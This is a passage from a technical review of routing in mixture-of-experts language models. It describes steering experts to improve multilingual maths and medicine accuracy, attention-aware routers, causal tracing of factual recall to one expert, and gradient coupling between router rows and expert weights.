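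$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \cdot \text{standard deviation}(s_1, \dots, s_N)$$

The best value of $\lambda$ was usually 0.5. In two of the six tests, they instead set the score just above the highest one, which forces the router to select the expert. All of the model's weights stayed fixed, and so did the rule for computing the other scores, while later layers and the generated text were free to change. Accuracy, averaged over the non-English languages, was:

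| Model | Experts boosted for maths | Maths, before | Maths, after | Medicine, before | Medicine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% | 58.9% | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% | 71.5% | 63.8% | 64.5% |

Most gains were 1 to 2 percentage points. The maths test has 250 problems in each of ten languages, so Qwen3's gain comes to about 40 more correct answers out of 2,500. Results for individual languages ranged from a gain of 9.6 points for Swahili in gpt-oss-20b to a loss of 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3. Bandarkar and colleagues chose the layers, the threshold for picking experts and the strength of the boost separately for each model. Such a search can produce small gains by luck if it uses the final test questions.

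The pattern of failures makes luck a less likely explanation. Suppressing experts never helped, and boosting them slightly outside the middle layers lowered accuracy. English accuracy on the maths test fell by 0.4 to 2.4 points in all three models. This makes sense if English text already reaches these experts and the boost only disturbs its routing.

The steering shows that using these experts more can improve answers, but not which feature of a Bengali sentence's hidden states kept its tokens away from them. Raising a score also increases the gate weight of an expert the router would have selected anyway, so some of the gain may come from weighting instead of selection. Boosting only the gate weights, with the original selection kept, would measure that part.

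### Changed routes and the next layer's attention

In *Attention-Aware Routing*, Kosmopoulou, Tsetsilas and colleagues (2026) gave OLMoE's routers both the hidden state and features computed from recent attention weights, which summarize how the model has been using the context. They froze the base model and trained only the routing parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model with attention features scored 3.37 percentage points higher than one whose routing parameters were trained without them.

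Changing the routing at one layer also made the next layer's attention concentrate more on attention sinks such as the first token. The attention parameters were frozen, so the change must have come from differences in what the experts added to the residual stream. This is direct evidence that expert selection can alter how the model gathers information from other tokens, which in turn affects the input to later routers.

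The effects depended on which layers used the new routers. Using them in all layers could make the model worse at recalling facts, while the gains in maths persisted when Kosmopoulou and colleagues used the new routers only in deeper layers. These routers receive an input that OLMoE's original routers lack. The results show that attention contains information useful for choosing experts, but the original routers can use that information only if it has already reached the hidden state.

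### Tracing a fact to one expert

A single expert sometimes accounts for much of a layer's effect on an answer. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the correct next token is "Virginia" and a false alternative is "Milan". They measured the gap between the two tokens' next-token scores, then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject (here, the road's name), which reduced the gap in favor of the correct token. They then restored parts of the original computation at the last position of the prompt and measured how much of the gap returned.

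In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, restoring the mixture-of-experts output at layer 44 raised the score difference by an average of 0.901. Restoring only expert 69's contribution to that output raised it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much. Lu and colleagues chose the layer and expert on 128 prompts and measured these effects on another 128. Other experts selected for the same prompts restored 0.400 less on average. Using expert 69's contribution from a prompt about a different fact had an effect of −0.032, so the expert does more than push the model towards plausible answers in general. Restoring its contribution for the original prompt made the correct token more probable in 67.2% of cases but never made it the top prediction.

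The result for Mixtral was different. Restoring layer 19 raised the score difference by 0.457, but the chosen expert accounted for only 0.099 and did worse than the other selected expert. The original pair did better than other pairs of experts, so the effect seems to come from the two experts together. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in results to Qwen3's larger number of experts.

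Lu and colleagues held the routing fixed within each run. To measure an expert's contribution $c_e$, they subtracted its output from the layer's output without letting the router choose a replacement or rescaling the other gate weights. They then added the difference between the two runs to the noisy run:

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noisy})$$

If the noise caused the router to drop the expert, $c_e(\text{noisy})$ is zero and the patch restores the expert's entire contribution. If the router still selected the expert, the patch restores only the change in its weighted output. The average of 0.463 combines both cases. Reporting them separately would show how much of the lost preference resulted from a changed selection and how much from a changed input to the same expert.

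### Why a router row and its expert learn from the same tokens

In all of these experiments, the router selects experts before they compute anything. During training, an expert's computation also influences selection, because each selection determines which tokens update an expert. Ahrac and colleagues call the result "geometric coupling", meaning that a router row and its expert's input weights learn from the same hidden states.

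An expert in most current models computes

$$E_i(x) = D_i\big(\text{SiLU}(G_i x) \odot U_i x\big)$$

where $G_i$ and $U_i$ are the input matrices, $D_i$ is the output matrix and SiLU is a smooth activation function. Take one row $u$ of $U_i$. It affects the loss $L$ only through the number $u \cdot x$. If we change $u$ by a small vector $v$, this number changes by $v \cdot x$, so the gradient must be a multiple of $x$. The router row $w_i$ likewise affects this layer's output only through the score $w_i \cdot x$. For a token that goes to expert $i$,

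$$\nabla_u L = \delta\, x, \qquad \nabla_{w_i} L = \gamma_i\, x$$

and the same argument works for the rows of $G_i$. The two multipliers are numbers that differ from token to token. If the gate weights come from a softmax over the selected experts, the formula in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* gives the router's multiplier as

$$\gamma_i = g_i \, \nabla_y L \cdot \big(E_i(x) - y\big)$$

where $y$ is the layer's combined output. When $\gamma_i$ is negative, moving $y$ towards this expert's output would lower the loss, and gradient descent raises the expert's score for that token. An unselected expert doesn't enter $y$, so neither its weights nor its router row receives an update from the prediction loss.

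With plain gradient descent and a step size of $\eta$, the weights after many tokens are

$$w_i = w_i^{(0)} - \eta \sum_t \gamma_{i,t}\, x_t, \qquad u = u^{(0)} - \eta \sum_t \delta_t\, x_t$$

Both sums run over the same tokens, those sent to expert $i$, but with different multipliers.

This doesn't guarantee that the router row and the expert's input weights point in similar directions. If an expert received only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the router row could become (1, 0.1) and the expert's row (0.1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.2. An expert in a real model receives far more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so almost any vector can be written as a weighted sum of its inputs. For the rows to align, the inputs must have something in common, such as a large average direction, or the multipliers must be related. Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge that AdamW's rescaling of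 the updates also prevents a guarantee. In models that compute the softmax over all experts, the router rows of unselected experts do receive small updates, because their scores appear in the denominator.

The evidence for alignment in trained models is mixed. Besides the link between router scores and the selected experts' responses, mentioned in the section on router weights, Ahrac and colleagues compared selected with unselected experts on the same tokens, measuring the response as the length of $G_i x$ or $U_i x$ in standard deviations:

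| Model | Difference for $G_i x$ | Layers where positive | Difference for $U_i x$ | Layers where positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.471 | 16 of 16 | +0.292 | 16 of 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.166 | 48 of 48 | −0.014 | 13 of 48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.008 | 22 of 40 | +0.281 | 39 of 40 |

In OLMoE, selected experts responded more strongly by both measures, but in each of the newer models only one measure showed a clear difference. In a model that Ahrac and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation between scores and responses fell when they paired router rows with the wrong experts, so it depends at least partly on the specific pairing of row and expert.

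### Removing the router's direction from the expert's input

As the section on router weights described, OLMoE's predictions usually became worse when Ahrac and colleagues removed the router direction from the experts' inputs while keeping the selection and the gate weights. Each selected expert received the altered input

$$x' = x - (\hat{w}_i \cdot x)\,\hat{w}_i$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the expert's own router row, scaled to length one. Later layers ran normally. The increase in loss, averaged over about 90,000 next-token predictions, varied widely between layers. A selection of layers, numbered from 1, shows the range, with the 32 perpendicular directions for comparison:

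| Layer | Increase in loss, router direction | Median increase, other directions | Rank of router direction among 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.0222 | 0.0005 | 2 |
| 12 | 0.0892 | 0.0016 | 2 |
| 13 | −0.0017 | 0.0014 | 33 |
| 14 | 0.1276 | 0.0057 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.1778 | 0.1118 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.0138 | 0.0029 | 5 |

Removing the router direction was among the five most damaging removals in 14 of 16 layers, but the most damaging in only one. The exception was layer 13, where removing it slightly improved the predictions. The selection and gate weights at the edited layer stayed fixed, so the damage must have begun with what the selected experts computed. Information available to the router therefore affects both which experts are selected and what those experts compute.

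The comparison probably overstates how much more this direction matters than others. The router tends to select an expert when $w_i \cdot x$ is large, so selected tokens may have an unusually large component along the router row. Removing that component can then change the input more than removing the component along another direction. Removing the same amount from the input along each direction would correct for this. Much of the removed component may also be nearly the same for every token that goes to the expert. If replacing it with its average over those tokens did little harm, the expert would be using the component mainly as a constant offset, not as information about the individual token.

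The hidden state $x$ goes to both the router and the experts, which complicates experiments that edit it. If editing the part of $x$ that affects the router's output changes the model's answer, the cause may be a different selection, a different input to the experts, or both. Giving the edited vector to only the router, only the experts, and both, in three separate runs, would distinguish the two effects at that layer.
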